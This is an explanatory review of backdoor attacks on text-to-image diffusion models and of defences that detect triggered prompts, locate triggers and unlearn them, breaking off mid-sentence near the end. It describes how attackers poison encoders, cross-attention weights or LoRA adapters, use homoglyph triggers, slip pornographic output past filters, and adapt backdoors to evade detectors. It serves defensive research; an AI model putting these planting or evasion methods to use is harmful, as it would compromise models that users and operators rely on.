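# Removing backdoors from text-to-image diffusion models by unlearning the trigger

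## What a backdoored image generator is and what the defender has to work with

A text-to-image diffusion model is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and gradually removes that noise until an image remains. Most security research on these models uses Stable Diffusion because its weights (the numbers set during training) are public. Anyone can also alter those weights and upload the result, and many companies and hobbyists build on copies whose history they cannot check.

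A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In text-to-image models, the trigger is usually a character, word or phrase in the prompt. The model draws what the user asked for when given a clean prompt, but draws what the attacker chose when given a triggered prompt, which is the same request with the trigger added. A defender who discovers the backdoor can discard the model or use unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it loses the association between the trigger and the attacker's chosen output but keeps its other abilities.

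### From prompt to picture

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, an image autoencoder and a U-Net, which does the denoising.

The prompt first goes through the text encoder, which in early versions of Stable Diffusion is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. As Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) describe in *Rickrolling the Artist*, the encoder puts the words in lower case, splits them into tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and pads the list to a fixed length. It then computes one vector for each token. These vectors, called text features, are the only form in which the prompt reaches the rest of the system. Each vector also reflects the tokens before it, so one odd character early in a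 prompt can change the vectors of everything after it.

The model generates the picture in compressed form. The autoencoder's encoder, $\mathcal{E}$, shrinks an image $x$ to a small array of numbers called a latent, $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and its decoder, $\mathcal{D}$, expands a latent back into an image. Generation begins with a latent of pure random noise. At each step, the U-Net takes the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the text features $c$, and predicts the noise in $z_t$. A sampling rule removes part of the predicted noise, and the result becomes the latent for the next step. After all the steps, typically some tens of them, the decoder expands the last latent into the picture of a boat.

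To train the U-Net, developers add known noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a captioned picture and adjust the network to reduce the squared error

$$\| \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon \|_2^2$$

averaged over many pictures, captions, noise samples and steps. Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net's prediction and $\theta$ stands for its weights. Predicted noise is the only thing the U-Net puts out, so every backdoor in the system, wherever it sits, ends up acting through this quantity.

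At generation time the U-Net makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the system combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s \cdot \big( \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) \big)$$

The difference in brackets is the prompt's contribution. The guidance scale $s$, which is at least 1, multiplies this difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. A trigger is part of the prompt, so guidance strengthens its contribution along with those of the boat and the lake.

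### How a word reaches a region of the image

Text features enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, and several defences work directly on these layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, write the operation at step $t$ as

$$M_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{Q_t K^T}{\sqrt{d}} \right), \qquad \text{output} = M_t V$$

The queries $Q_t = W_Q\,\phi(z_t)$ come from the partly denoised image, where $\phi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's internal representation of the latent $z_t$ at each location. The keys $K = W_K\,\tau(x)$ and values $V = W_V\,\tau(x)$ come from the text features $\tau(x)$, where $x$ now denotes the prompt. Training sets the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Each key vector has $d$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the products from growing with $d$.

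The matrix $Q_t$ has one row for each image location and $K$ has one row for each token, so $Q_t K^T$ has one number for each pairing of a location with a token. The softmax turns each location's numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, which determine how much that location draws on "boat", "on", "lake" and the other tokens. One token's weights across all locations, arranged in the shape of the image, are its cross-attention map. The map is high where the image draws heavily on that token and low elsewhere. A prompt of $L$ tokens gives $L$ maps at every step, and Wang and colleagues average each token's maps over 50 steps to get one map per token.

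Because the attention weights at a location add up to 1, a trigger that gains weight there leaves less for the other words. The attention map determines where a token affects the image, and the value vector determines what the token contributes. A backdoor can work through either. The keys and values depend only on the text, so for a given prompt they stay the same at every step, while the queries change as the image forms.

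### What a backdoor is, more exactly

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, define a successful attack by two conditions. Let $f_\theta$ be the original model and $f_{\theta'}$ the backdoored one, $s$ a clean prompt, $s \oplus \rho$ the same prompt with the trigger $\rho$, and $m$ the attacker's content. The attack succeeds if

$$P\big(m \in f_{\theta'}(s \oplus \rho)\big) \approx 1 \quad \text{while} \quad \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(s), f_{\theta'}(s)\big) < \epsilon$$

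for some small $\epsilon$ (a tolerance here, no longer the noise), where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The first condition makes the backdoor dependable and the second makes it hard to notice. Somebody who tries out a downloaded model on ordinary prompts will see ordinary pictures.

A backdoor exists because someone altered the model's weights, so in principle a defender can remove it by undoing that change. This distinguishes it from an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to fool an unaltered model.

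Struppek and colleagues concentrated on using homoglyphs as triggers. These are characters from other alphabets that look like Latin letters but have different codes. Few users would type one by accident, but an attacker could offer a prompt-writing tool that inserts it. Other attacks use ordinary phrases that users will type anyway. Zhai and colleagues also mention attackers who enter the trigger themselves to get pornographic images past a content filter.

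### Where the association can sit

*Rickrolling the Artist*, by Struppek and colleagues, places the backdoor in Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder and leaves every other component unchanged. In the main example, a Cyrillic "o" in a prompt for a boat on a lake makes the model produce pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The U-Net still works normally, but it draws the wrong scene because the text features it receives describe the wrong scene. One encoder could hold 32 backdoors at once with only a slight loss of accuracy on an image-recognition test. The backdoors also carried over to other software that used the encoder. In an image search tool, triggered queries returned pictures close to the attacker's target descriptions. Because the damage is confined to the encoder, a defender who has a trustworthy copy of the same CLIP encoder can replace the backdoored one, unless someone has since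 trained the encoder further for their own purposes.

The cross-attention weights are a second location. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, about 2.2% of the model's parameters. After the change, the text features of the trigger pass through the altered matrices $W^*$ and come out close to where the target's features would land in the original model:

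$$\| W^* c_{tr} - W c_{ta} \|_2^2 < \tau$$

with $c_{tr}$ for the trigger's features, $c_{ta}$ for the target's and $\tau$ for a small threshold. The trigger can be a phrase as plain as "beautiful cat", with a gun as the target, while "beautiful" and "cat" separately keep their meanings. *T2IShield* sorts attacks into those on the text encoder and those on the U-Net, and EvilEdit falls into the second group, since the cross-attention layers are inside the U-Net. It deserves a place of its own all the same. The encoder in an EvilEdit model is untouched and the trigger's text features are normal, so a defender who inspects or repairs only the encoder will miss the problem.

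BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, affects the U-Net more broadly. The network learns to predict different noise when the prompt contains the trigger, and this association isn't stored in any single place in its weights. VillanDiffusion, an attack by Chou and colleagues that *T2IShield* uses as a test case, also leaves the text encoder unchanged. It puts the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that users download to give a model a new style or subject. While the adapter is still a separate file, the defender can stop loading it and give up the style or subject it adds. This is no longer possible once someone has merged the adapter into the main weights.

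Personalisation attacks can fall on either side. Personalisation teaches a model a new subject, such as the user's own dog, from a few photographs. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can use it to create a backdoor by pairing a name with pictures of something else. In one example, the words "beautiful car" make the model generate pictures of a particular Chow Chow.

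The backdoor's location depends on the personalisation method. Textual Inversion adds a new token and its vector to the text encoder's dictionary and leaves the U-Net unchanged. The backdoor is therefore on the text side, and the model never produces the attacker's object without the new token. DreamBooth keeps the existing dictionary and changes the U-Net. Its backdoors are less reliable because the U-Net still holds its old association for "dog", so a triggered prompt containing that word sometimes yields the attacker's object and sometimes an ordinary dog. If a defender tries a suspected trigger once and gets a normal picture, that is weak evidence that the trigger is harmless.

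### What the attacker can obtain

An attacker has many more options with an image generator than with an image classifier, where they can only force a wrong label. Researchers commonly distinguish five kinds of target.

| Target | What a triggered prompt yields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same picture every time, whatever else the prompt asks for | A harmful image that the attacker picked in advance |
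| Patch | The requested scene with a set block of pixels in it | A patch in the top-left corner (BadT2I) |
| Added object | The requested scene plus something the user did not ask for | An extra object that a hidden attribute brings in (Rickrolling) |
| Replaced object | The requested scene with one thing exchanged for another | A cat where the prompt has a dog (BadT2I); a speed limit sign for a stop sign (EvilEdit) |
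| Style | The requested scene with a different look | Black-and-white pictures (BadT2I) |

These categories overlap slightly. In one form of Rickrolling, the trigger makes the model follow a hidden description chosen by the attacker instead of the user's prompt. The images still vary from one run to the next, as they would for any prompt, but they need not contain anything the user asked for. For some prompts, Struppek and colleagues had to replace more than one character before all traces of the original request disappeared.

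How easily a defender can see the backdoor depends on its target. A patch in a corner is easy to see and occupies one region, which a removal method can try to correct. A change of style affects the whole image. When the backdoor replaces one object with another, the image may look normal, such as a well-drawn cat, and the fault is visible only when the image is compared with the prompt. Replacement also makes removal harder when the trigger is itself a meaningful word. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that draws a zebra for "dog", where careless unlearning can make the model lose its concept of a dog.

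### What the defender may have

Defences make different assumptions about what the defender can access and knows. Access to the weights matters most, because unlearning a backdoor means changing them. A company that runs a model on its own servers has this access, but an outside auditor usually does not, for reasons of trade secrecy. *Backdoor Sentinel* therefore gives the auditor a log of the U-Net's noise predictions and about 500 clean samples as a baseline. The auditor checks the log for signs of a backdoor, and the company then repairs the model. *T2IShield* describes a defender who can read and patch the weights but does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

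Defenders also vary in how much they know about the trigger. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues assume that the defender knows the whole phrase, though they report that their method remains fairly effective with only part of it. This is a large assumption, because in practice somebody has to find the trigger first, perhaps from a user's complaint about a strange picture or with a detection tool. Wang, Gu and colleagues object that existing unlearning methods depend heavily on locating the trigger accurately, and that this is very hard because triggers vary so much.

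Clean images are the third resource. A defender who had the original, unpoisoned pictures could pair them with triggered prompts and fine-tune the model (train it further) until the trigger had no effect. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues include this procedure in their comparison but call it largely impractical because the original pictures are typically unavailable. This objection is fair for the original training set but less convincing for clean images in general, because public collections of captioned photographs are free to download. They took 10,000 image-caption pairs from one such collection, MS-COCO, for their own experiments.

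The last resource is a clean reference model, a version of the same generator from before the attack. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes a company that unknowingly downloads a backdoored model, fine-tunes it on private data and puts it into service. Switching to the clean official release would remove the backdoor, but the company would lose everything it has added. The company can still use the release as a standard of comparison, which is how the repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel* uses a reference model.

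A defender who has the weights and the trigger but neither of the other two can still use the backdoored model's behaviour on clean prompts. The attacker preserved this behaviour to avoid detection, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues build their method on it.

### Why triggers in the noise are a different problem

Much of the literature on defending diffusion models deals with triggers in the starting noise, and its tools do not carry over to triggers in the prompt. An unconditional diffusion model takes no prompt. It turns random noise into an image that resembles its training pictures, so an attacker can only mark the noise. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a small white box in the starting noise that makes the model produce a predefined image.

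Marked noise does not follow the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that the sampler normally draws from, and defenders can exploit the difference. DisDet, a detector discussed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues in *T2IShield*, measures how far the starting noise departs from a Gaussian and finds nearly all triggered samples. TERD and Diff-Cleanse try to reconstruct the trigger pattern from the model, and Elijah uses the shift in distribution to detect the backdoor and retrain the model.

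A text trigger does not change the starting noise. The sampler draws the same random latent for "a boat on a lake" whether the "o" is Latin or Cyrillic, so DisDet has no discrepancy to measure, and methods that reconstruct a trigger from noise patterns search in the wrong place. Those methods would also need a different search procedure for text, because an algorithm can adjust the continuous values of a noise pattern by small amounts, but tokens come from a fixed dictionary with nothing between one token and the next. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues therefore judge Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse to be of limited use against text triggers. VillanDiffusion covers attacks on both kinds of model, so a report that a defence was tested "against VillanDiffusion" may refer to noise triggers, text triggers or both.

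### How researchers score a repair

A repaired model has to ignore the trigger and still draw well, and researchers measure the two separately. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that still produce the attacker's content. Removal accuracy approaches the same question from the other end:

$$\text{removal accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of clean images}}{\text{number of triggered test prompts}}$$

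The two add up to 100% if every picture counts either as clean or as showing the attacker's content. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used 100 test prompts and had people decide whether the patch or style was present.

For image quality the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images, often real photographs and generated ones, through the statistics of their features in an image-recognition network:

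$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated sets, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariances, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 17.05 on 10,000 MS-COCO captions in tests by Struppek and colleagues. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to score how good a single picture looks, so it needs no second set of images. Higher is better. It does not check the picture against the prompt, so a good picture of a cat can score well when the user asked for a dog.

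## Detecting triggered prompts and locating the trigger

Most methods for unlearning a backdoor need the trigger, or at least a prompt that contains it, so the defender usually has to find one first. Detection determines whether a prompt activates a backdoor, and localisation identifies the tokens responsible. The detectors in this section all check one prompt at a time, typically while the model is deployed, so they can catch a trigger only when someone uses it.

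### What a trigger does to the attention maps

T2IShield, the first detector built for text triggers, uses cross-attention maps. In a clean prompt, each word's map follows its own part of the picture. Wang and colleagues found that in triggered prompts, the other tokens' maps resemble the trigger's, which they call the "Assimilation Phenomenon". In their explanation, a trigger can force the attacker's content into the picture only by suppressing what the other words would contribute.

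How alike the maps become depends on the attack. Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder, makes them alike in both shape and strength. VillanDiffusion, whose backdoor is in a LoRA adapter, makes them alike only in shape. Their strength still differs from token to token, as in clean prompts, which makes VillanDiffusion harder to detect.

T2IShield has two tests for assimilation. The simpler one measures how far a prompt's maps lie from their average:

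$$F = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \big\| M^{(i)} - \bar{M} \big\|_F$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$ averaged over the 50 steps, and $\bar{M}$ is the average of the prompt's $L$ maps. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a grid's squared entries. $F$ is small when all the maps look like the trigger's, so the test flags a prompt as triggered when $F$ is below 2.5.

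Wang and colleagues set that threshold by running 3,000 benign prompts from a public collection of real users' prompts and 3,000 backdoor samples, which they made by inserting triggers into benign prompts. The two groups still overlapped considerably because $F$ reduces all the maps to one measure of spread.

The other test keeps more of the structure. It flattens each map into a list of numbers and compresses the list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It then computes the covariance matrix

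$$C = \frac{X^T X}{L-1}$$

where row $i$ of the matrix $X$ is the compressed map of token $i$ minus the average over all $L$ tokens. The matrix records which features of the maps rise and fall together. Ordinary straight-line distances are a poor guide to how alike two covariance matrices are, so the test takes the matrix logarithm of $C$ before passing it to a linear classifier. The classifier, linear discriminant analysis, looks for the direction that separates clean from triggered samples most widely relative to the spread within each group. Wang and colleagues trained it on the same 6,000 samples.

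They then tested both methods on 3,000 other benign prompts and 3,000 backdoor samples with eight new triggers and new targets. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are triggered) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that are flagged). The covariance test reached an average F1 of 88.9% and the Frobenius test 86.5%. On Rickrolling alone, the Frobenius test did better, with 95.0% against 90.8%. On VillanDiffusion, it scored 78.0% against the covariance test's 86.9%, and a third of the prompts it flagged were clean. Each test takes about a hundredth of a second, but it can run only after a full generation has produced the maps.

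This test used new triggers with the same attacks the classifier was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained the covariance classifier on one attack and tested it on the other, its F1 fell to between 79% and 80%.

### Judging by the pictures

UFID, a detector by Guan and colleagues, is meant for defenders who can only send prompts and look at the resulting images, and so can't test attention maps. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how UFID makes several altered versions of a prompt, generates an image from each and measures how similar the images are. Altered versions of a clean prompt give varied images. If the trigger survives the alterations and forces nearly the same image every time, UFID flags the prompt.

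This method works well when the attacker's target is a fixed image. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it fails for object replacement, where the trigger changes one object in each picture and the rest varies as usual. Pictures from altered versions of a triggered prompt then differ from each other about as much as those from clean prompts.

BlackMirror introduces a detector of the same name that compares each picture with its prompt. A language model lists the objects that the prompt names. A vision-language model, which can describe images and answer questions about them, lists the objects in the picture several times, and the detector keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. It then treats an object as suspect if it appears in the picture but not in the prompt, or the reverse.

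Most of these discrepancies are harmless, since image generators often add or omit objects. BlackMirror therefore removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates more pictures (five by default) and checks whether the discrepancy persists. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog with an umbrella on a park bench, and the picture shows a cat instead of the dog. If cats keep appearing after BlackMirror removes the umbrella and the bench from the prompt, a backdoor is the likely cause. BlackMirror uses similar checks for patches and styles.

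BlackMirror needs the repeat check, which cut the share of clean prompts it flagged from 93% to 15% on average. Its F1 averaged 89.5% over eight combinations of attack and target, against 72.3% for UFID. UFID did better only on VillanDiffusion, the one attack in the set that produces a fixed image. BlackMirror also identifies the attacker's content, which is useful for checking a repair later. It relies on the vision-language model to detect the discrepancy, so it could miss a subtle change.

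### Measurements during denoising

A defender with access to the model's internal values can look for the trigger's effects before the picture is finished. NaviT2I, a detector by Zhai and colleagues, masks each token of a prompt in turn and measures how much the activations of the model's neurons change at the start of denoising. It adjusts each result for how much the masking changes the prompt's meaning, since removing "boat" from a prompt about a boat should have a large effect. If a token's adjusted effect differs greatly from the others, NaviT2I marks the prompt as triggered. Longer prompts require more computation because each masked version needs its own run.

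Dynamic Attention Analysis returns to the attention maps but measures how they change over time. It comes from the group that built T2IShield. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, concentrate on the token that the text encoder adds to mark the end of the prompt, which carries a summary of the whole text. In a clean prompt, attention moves from this end token to the important words during denoising, so the end token's map changes faster than the average map. In a triggered prompt it changes more slowly. The simpler version of the detector adds up the difference over a few steps:

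$$\sum_{j=t}^{t+s} \left( \big\| M_L^{j+1} - M_L^{j} \big\|_F - \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} \big\| M_i^{j+1} - M_i^{j} \big\|_F \right)$$

Here $M_i^j$ is the map of token $i$ at step $j$, counted from the start of generation, and token $L$ is the end token. Wang and colleagues start at step 3 and set $s$ to 2. A low total indicates a trigger. A more elaborate version treats the maps as nodes in a network, with stronger links between similar maps, and uses a differential equation to track how they change together.

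Both versions need only the first few steps, so they take about 0.3 and 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield and 47 for UFID on the same hardware. A service could therefore stop a triggered prompt before finishing the picture. The elaborate version averaged an F1 of 79.5% over five attacks, with its lowest score, 60.5%, on BadT2I.

The detectors so far observe the model as it normally runs. SET, the detector that Li and colleagues propose in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturbs it on purpose. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax,

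$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\, V$$

and measures the mean squared difference between $R^{\lambda}$ and the normal output $R^{1}$. A factor below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a factor above 1 concentrates it on the strongest. SET uses five factors between 0.2 and 20 over the first five denoising steps. It then learns a compact region that holds the responses of 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose response falls outside.

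Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem showing that, for scaling factors $\lambda$ close to 1, the average response of each kind of prompt grows as $\Gamma(\lambda - 1)^2$. If the coefficient $\Gamma$ differs between clean and triggered prompts, scaling separates the two averages. The theorem assumes this difference without proving it, and the factors used in practice are far from 1, so the evidence for SET comes from its experiments.

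In those experiments SET had the highest average AUC over five attacks, at 95.1%. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. It does not depend on a threshold, and guessing gives 50%. However, small changes to SET's settings lowered the AUC to below 50%. Training on 600 clean prompts instead of 1,000 gave 37.8%, and training on 1,200 gave 44.5%. Reading three denoising steps instead of five gave 42.0%. A defender who has no triggered prompts to test against could not tell whether the published settings suit a different model.

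NDDL, short for Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning, also trains on clean prompts alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, summarise each denoising step with twelve kinds of measurement taken from the attention weights, the latent and the predicted noise. One is how evenly attention spreads over the tokens, and another is how much the latent has changed since the previous step. A small network learns to predict the next step's summary $r_{t+1}$ from the current one. At detection time the error is

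$$E_t = \frac{1}{d} \big\| r_{t+1} - \hat{r}_{t+1} \big\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{r}_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $d$ the number of values in the summary. NDDL averages the errors over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score, so that a brief disturbance does not disappear in the average of the whole run. The threshold comes from the scores of clean prompts.

On BadT2I, accuracy was about 59% to 64% with attention, latent or noise measurements alone, and 99% with all three together. NDDL worked best when measuring in the middle third of denoising, whereas NaviT2I, Dynamic Attention Analysis and SET measure near the start.

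### Jumps between adjacent noise predictions

TNC-Detect needs the least access of the detectors that look inside the generation process. It is the detection half of *Backdoor Sentinel*, in which the auditor receives a log of the U-Net's noise predictions but not the weights. Wang and colleagues found that under a clean prompt the prediction changes smoothly from one step to the next, while under a triggered prompt it jumps at certain steps. They measure the change as

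$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c) = \mathrm{MSE}\big( \hat{\epsilon}_t(c),\, \hat{\epsilon}_{t-1}(c) \big)$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}_t(c)$ is the noise predicted at step $t$ for prompt $c$, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two arrays. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, although a high value means low consistency.

The auditor runs 500 clean prompts and computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this quantity at each step. An obvious rule would flag any prompt that exceeds the mean by three standard deviations. Wang and colleagues found that this rule raised too many false alarms in the later, steadier steps, while a limit of six standard deviations missed triggers in the early ones. They therefore let the multiplier vary:

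$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t \sigma_t, \qquad k_t = k_{\min} + (k_{\max} - k_{\min}) \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest standard deviations among the steps the detector checks, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $k_{\min} = 2.5$ and $k_{\max} = 6$, the step where clean prompts vary most gets a multiplier of 2.5, the step where they vary least gets 6, and a step with a standard deviation halfway between those two gets 4.25. The detector flags a prompt if its value exceeds $\tau_t$ at any checked step.

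In a run of 50 steps, the detector checks steps 50 to 20, which are roughly the first 60% because step numbers count down during generation. Wang and colleagues report an average of about 8 steps per prompt, but the detector must check the whole window before it can clear a clean prompt, so that average can apply only to prompts it flags. In a service that generates the picture anyway, the extra computation is negligible whether or not the prompt is flagged.

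The detector also reports the steps at which the jumps occur. TNC-Detox, the repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel*, uses these steps to select which part of the denoising process to retrain.

Detection accuracy against BadT2I stayed between 91% and 95% when Wang and colleagues changed the sampling rule. The guidance scale mattered much more because it changes the size of the jumps, and detection deteriorated badly when the clean baseline used a different scale from the prompt being tested. An auditor therefore needs a separate baseline for each guidance scale that users can choose.

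Wang and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the method. An attacker can train the backdoored model to keep adjacent predictions close together, which weakens detection but also spoils the model's pictures, with or without the trigger. Confining the backdoor to the late steps outside the window gave an attack success rate of zero, because by then the model is only refining details.

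### How the detectors compare

*Backdoor Sentinel* tests T2IShield, UFID, NaviT2I and TNC-Detect on five attacks against Stable Diffusion 1.4. Half of the test prompts contain a trigger, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Detector | BadT2I, one-token trigger | BadT2I, sentence trigger | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | DreamBooth backdoor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, Frobenius | 0.516 | 0.496 | 0.510 | 0.637 | 0.531 | 0.538 |
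| T2IShield, covariance | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.491 | 0.724 | 0.591 | 0.565 |
| UFID | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.542 | 0.919 | 0.667 | 0.645 |
| NaviT2I | 0.914 | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.939 | 0.527 | 0.751 |
| TNC-Detect | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.744 | 0.962 | 0.749 | 0.861 |

VillanDiffusion, which replaces the entire picture, is the easiest attack for every detector to catch. NaviT2I does little better than guessing on the DreamBooth backdoor. Wang and colleagues explain that this backdoor barely disturbs the early steps, which NaviT2I measures, and that its effects appear in the middle steps or later. Even TNC-Detect misjudges a quarter of the prompts for EvilEdit and DreamBooth, the two attacks that swap one object for another.

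T2IShield's results in the table differ sharply from the F1 of 88.9% in its own paper because the two tests used different attacks. Its developers tested it on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, where the attacker's content takes over the picture. The table does not include Rickrolling, and four of its five attacks add a patch or replace an object. In those four, most of the picture still follows the prompt, so the other words keep their own attention maps and there is little assimilation to measure.

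The choice of score also makes the gap look larger. On a balanced test, a detector that flags every prompt has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67%.

Wang and colleagues, who developed T2IShield, have since confirmed the weakness. When they tested the covariance classifier for their work on Dynamic Attention Analysis, its F1 was 97.6% on Rickrolling and 88.0% on VillanDiffusion, but 1.7% on EvilEdit and zero on BadT2I and on IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure. They attribute the low scores to newer attacks leaving weaker traces in the attention maps.

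A badly placed threshold explains some of the failures. On IBA, the Frobenius test had an AUC of 94.1% but an F1 of only 0.7%. $F$ did separate clean from triggered prompts, but almost all the triggered ones lay above the threshold of 2.5. A defender could correct this by choosing a better threshold. On EvilEdit, the AUC was 57.1%, so no threshold would help much.

Results for the same detector and attack differ widely between papers. The covariance test is about 51% accurate on BadT2I in *Backdoor Sentinel* and 97% accurate in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. BadT2I can add a patch, replace an object or change the style, which may explain part of the difference.

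NaviT2I's accuracy on EvilEdit is 63% in *Backdoor Sentinel*, 61% in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* and 95% in the paper on NDDL. The 95% suggests that the NDDL paper used an easier test, so NDDL's 98.5% on EvilEdit is less impressive than it looks beside TNC-Detect's 74%. The evidence for NDDL is stronger on STEBA, a recent attack by Pan and colleagues, where its accuracy was 96.8% and the next best detector's was 89.3%. Wang and colleagues did not test SET or NDDL, and the papers introducing those two include no tests of TNC-Detect, so how the three rank is unknown.

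False alarms matter more in practice than these balanced tests suggest, because real users rarely type a trigger. In the tests by Li and colleagues, BlackMirror flagged 15% of clean prompts and NaviT2I flagged 9%. If 10 prompts in 10,000 contain a trigger, BlackMirror would flag about 1,500 clean prompts along with 9 or 10 triggered ones. The defender therefore needs a further check before changing the model. T2IShield uses localisation both for this check and to find the trigger.

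### Locating the trigger by binary search

T2IShield's search assumes that any part of the prompt that contains the whole trigger will still produce the attacker's content. It splits a flagged prompt in half, generates a picture from the first half and compares it with the picture from the full prompt. If the two are similar enough, the search continues inside the first half. Otherwise it tries the second half. If neither half gives a similar picture, T2IShield treats the prompt as a false alarm.

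For an eight-token prompt with a one-token trigger at position 6, the search needs five pictures in addition to the one the defender already has from the full prompt.

| Test image | Tokens used | Similar to the original? | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | No | Tries tokens 5–8 |
| 2 | 5–8 | Yes | Splits them |
| 3 | 5–6 | Yes | Splits them |
| 4 | 5 | No | Tries token 6 |
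| 5 | 6 | Yes | Reports token 6 as the trigger |

The search has to generate the second image even though the first has ruled out tokens 1 to 4, because the prompt may contain no trigger. Finding a trigger at position 1 would take three test images, and finding one at position 8 would take six. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 seconds to generate one image on the same graphics card. This is too slow to run on every prompt in a busy service but acceptable for the few that a detector flags.

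Now suppose the trigger consists of two tokens, at positions 4 and 5, and works only when both are present. Splitting the prompt in half between them separates the two tokens. Neither half produces the attacker's content, so the search stops after two test images and wrongly clears the prompt.

The algorithm has a setting for the length of the trigger, but changing it from one token to two does not solve the problem. The search would then find a two-token trigger, such as EvilEdit's "beautiful cat", at positions 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8, but miss one at 2–3, 4–5 or 6–7, because a split falls between its tokens. With the setting at one, which Wang and colleagues used, the search misses the trigger at all seven positions because it keeps splitting until the tokens are apart.

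Comparing pictures can also cause errors. If the trigger adds only a small patch, half of the prompt may produce a different scene with the same patch, and a measure of overall similarity could miss the match. If one word dominates a clean prompt, such as "dog", the picture for that word alone may look so much like the picture for the full prompt that the search wrongly identifies the word as a trigger.

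Wang and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 backdoor samples and 1,000 benign ones. They reported a localisation F1 of 86.4%, using CLIP to measure similarity and a threshold of 0.85. CLIP did better than DINOv2, another image-recognition network, at all five thresholds they tried. The backdoor samples again came from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, and the search assumed a one-token trigger, so the result is weak evidence of how the search would perform on phrases, patches or replaced objects. Once the search has found a trigger, T2IShield edits the model to treat that token as an empty prompt.

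### Locating the trigger by substitution

NDDL leaves the prompt whole and changes one token at a time. It replaces the token with words that carry little meaning, such as "the", "some" or "with", and recalculates the prompt's anomaly score $S$ each time. The score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = S(p) - \operatorname{median}_{v}\, S\big(p^{(i \to v)}\big)$$

where $p^{(i \to v)}$ is the prompt $p$ with word $v$ in place of token $i$. A large $C_i$ means that the prompt looks much more normal without that token, and NDDL then counts the token as part of the trigger. Beforehand, Li and colleagues try the substitute words in clean prompts and drop any that change the score noticeably, so that an odd substitution does not distort the result.

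This method suits triggers of several tokens. In the example with a trigger at positions 4 and 5, replacing either token deactivates the backdoor, so both should receive a high score. The method needs many more runs than a binary search, since eight tokens with five substitute words for each require 40 runs in addition to the original. It could also fail if a prompt contained the same trigger twice, because replacing one copy would leave the other active.

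Li and colleagues compared three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by exact trigger recovery, the percentage of triggered prompts for which a method identifies all the trigger tokens correctly.

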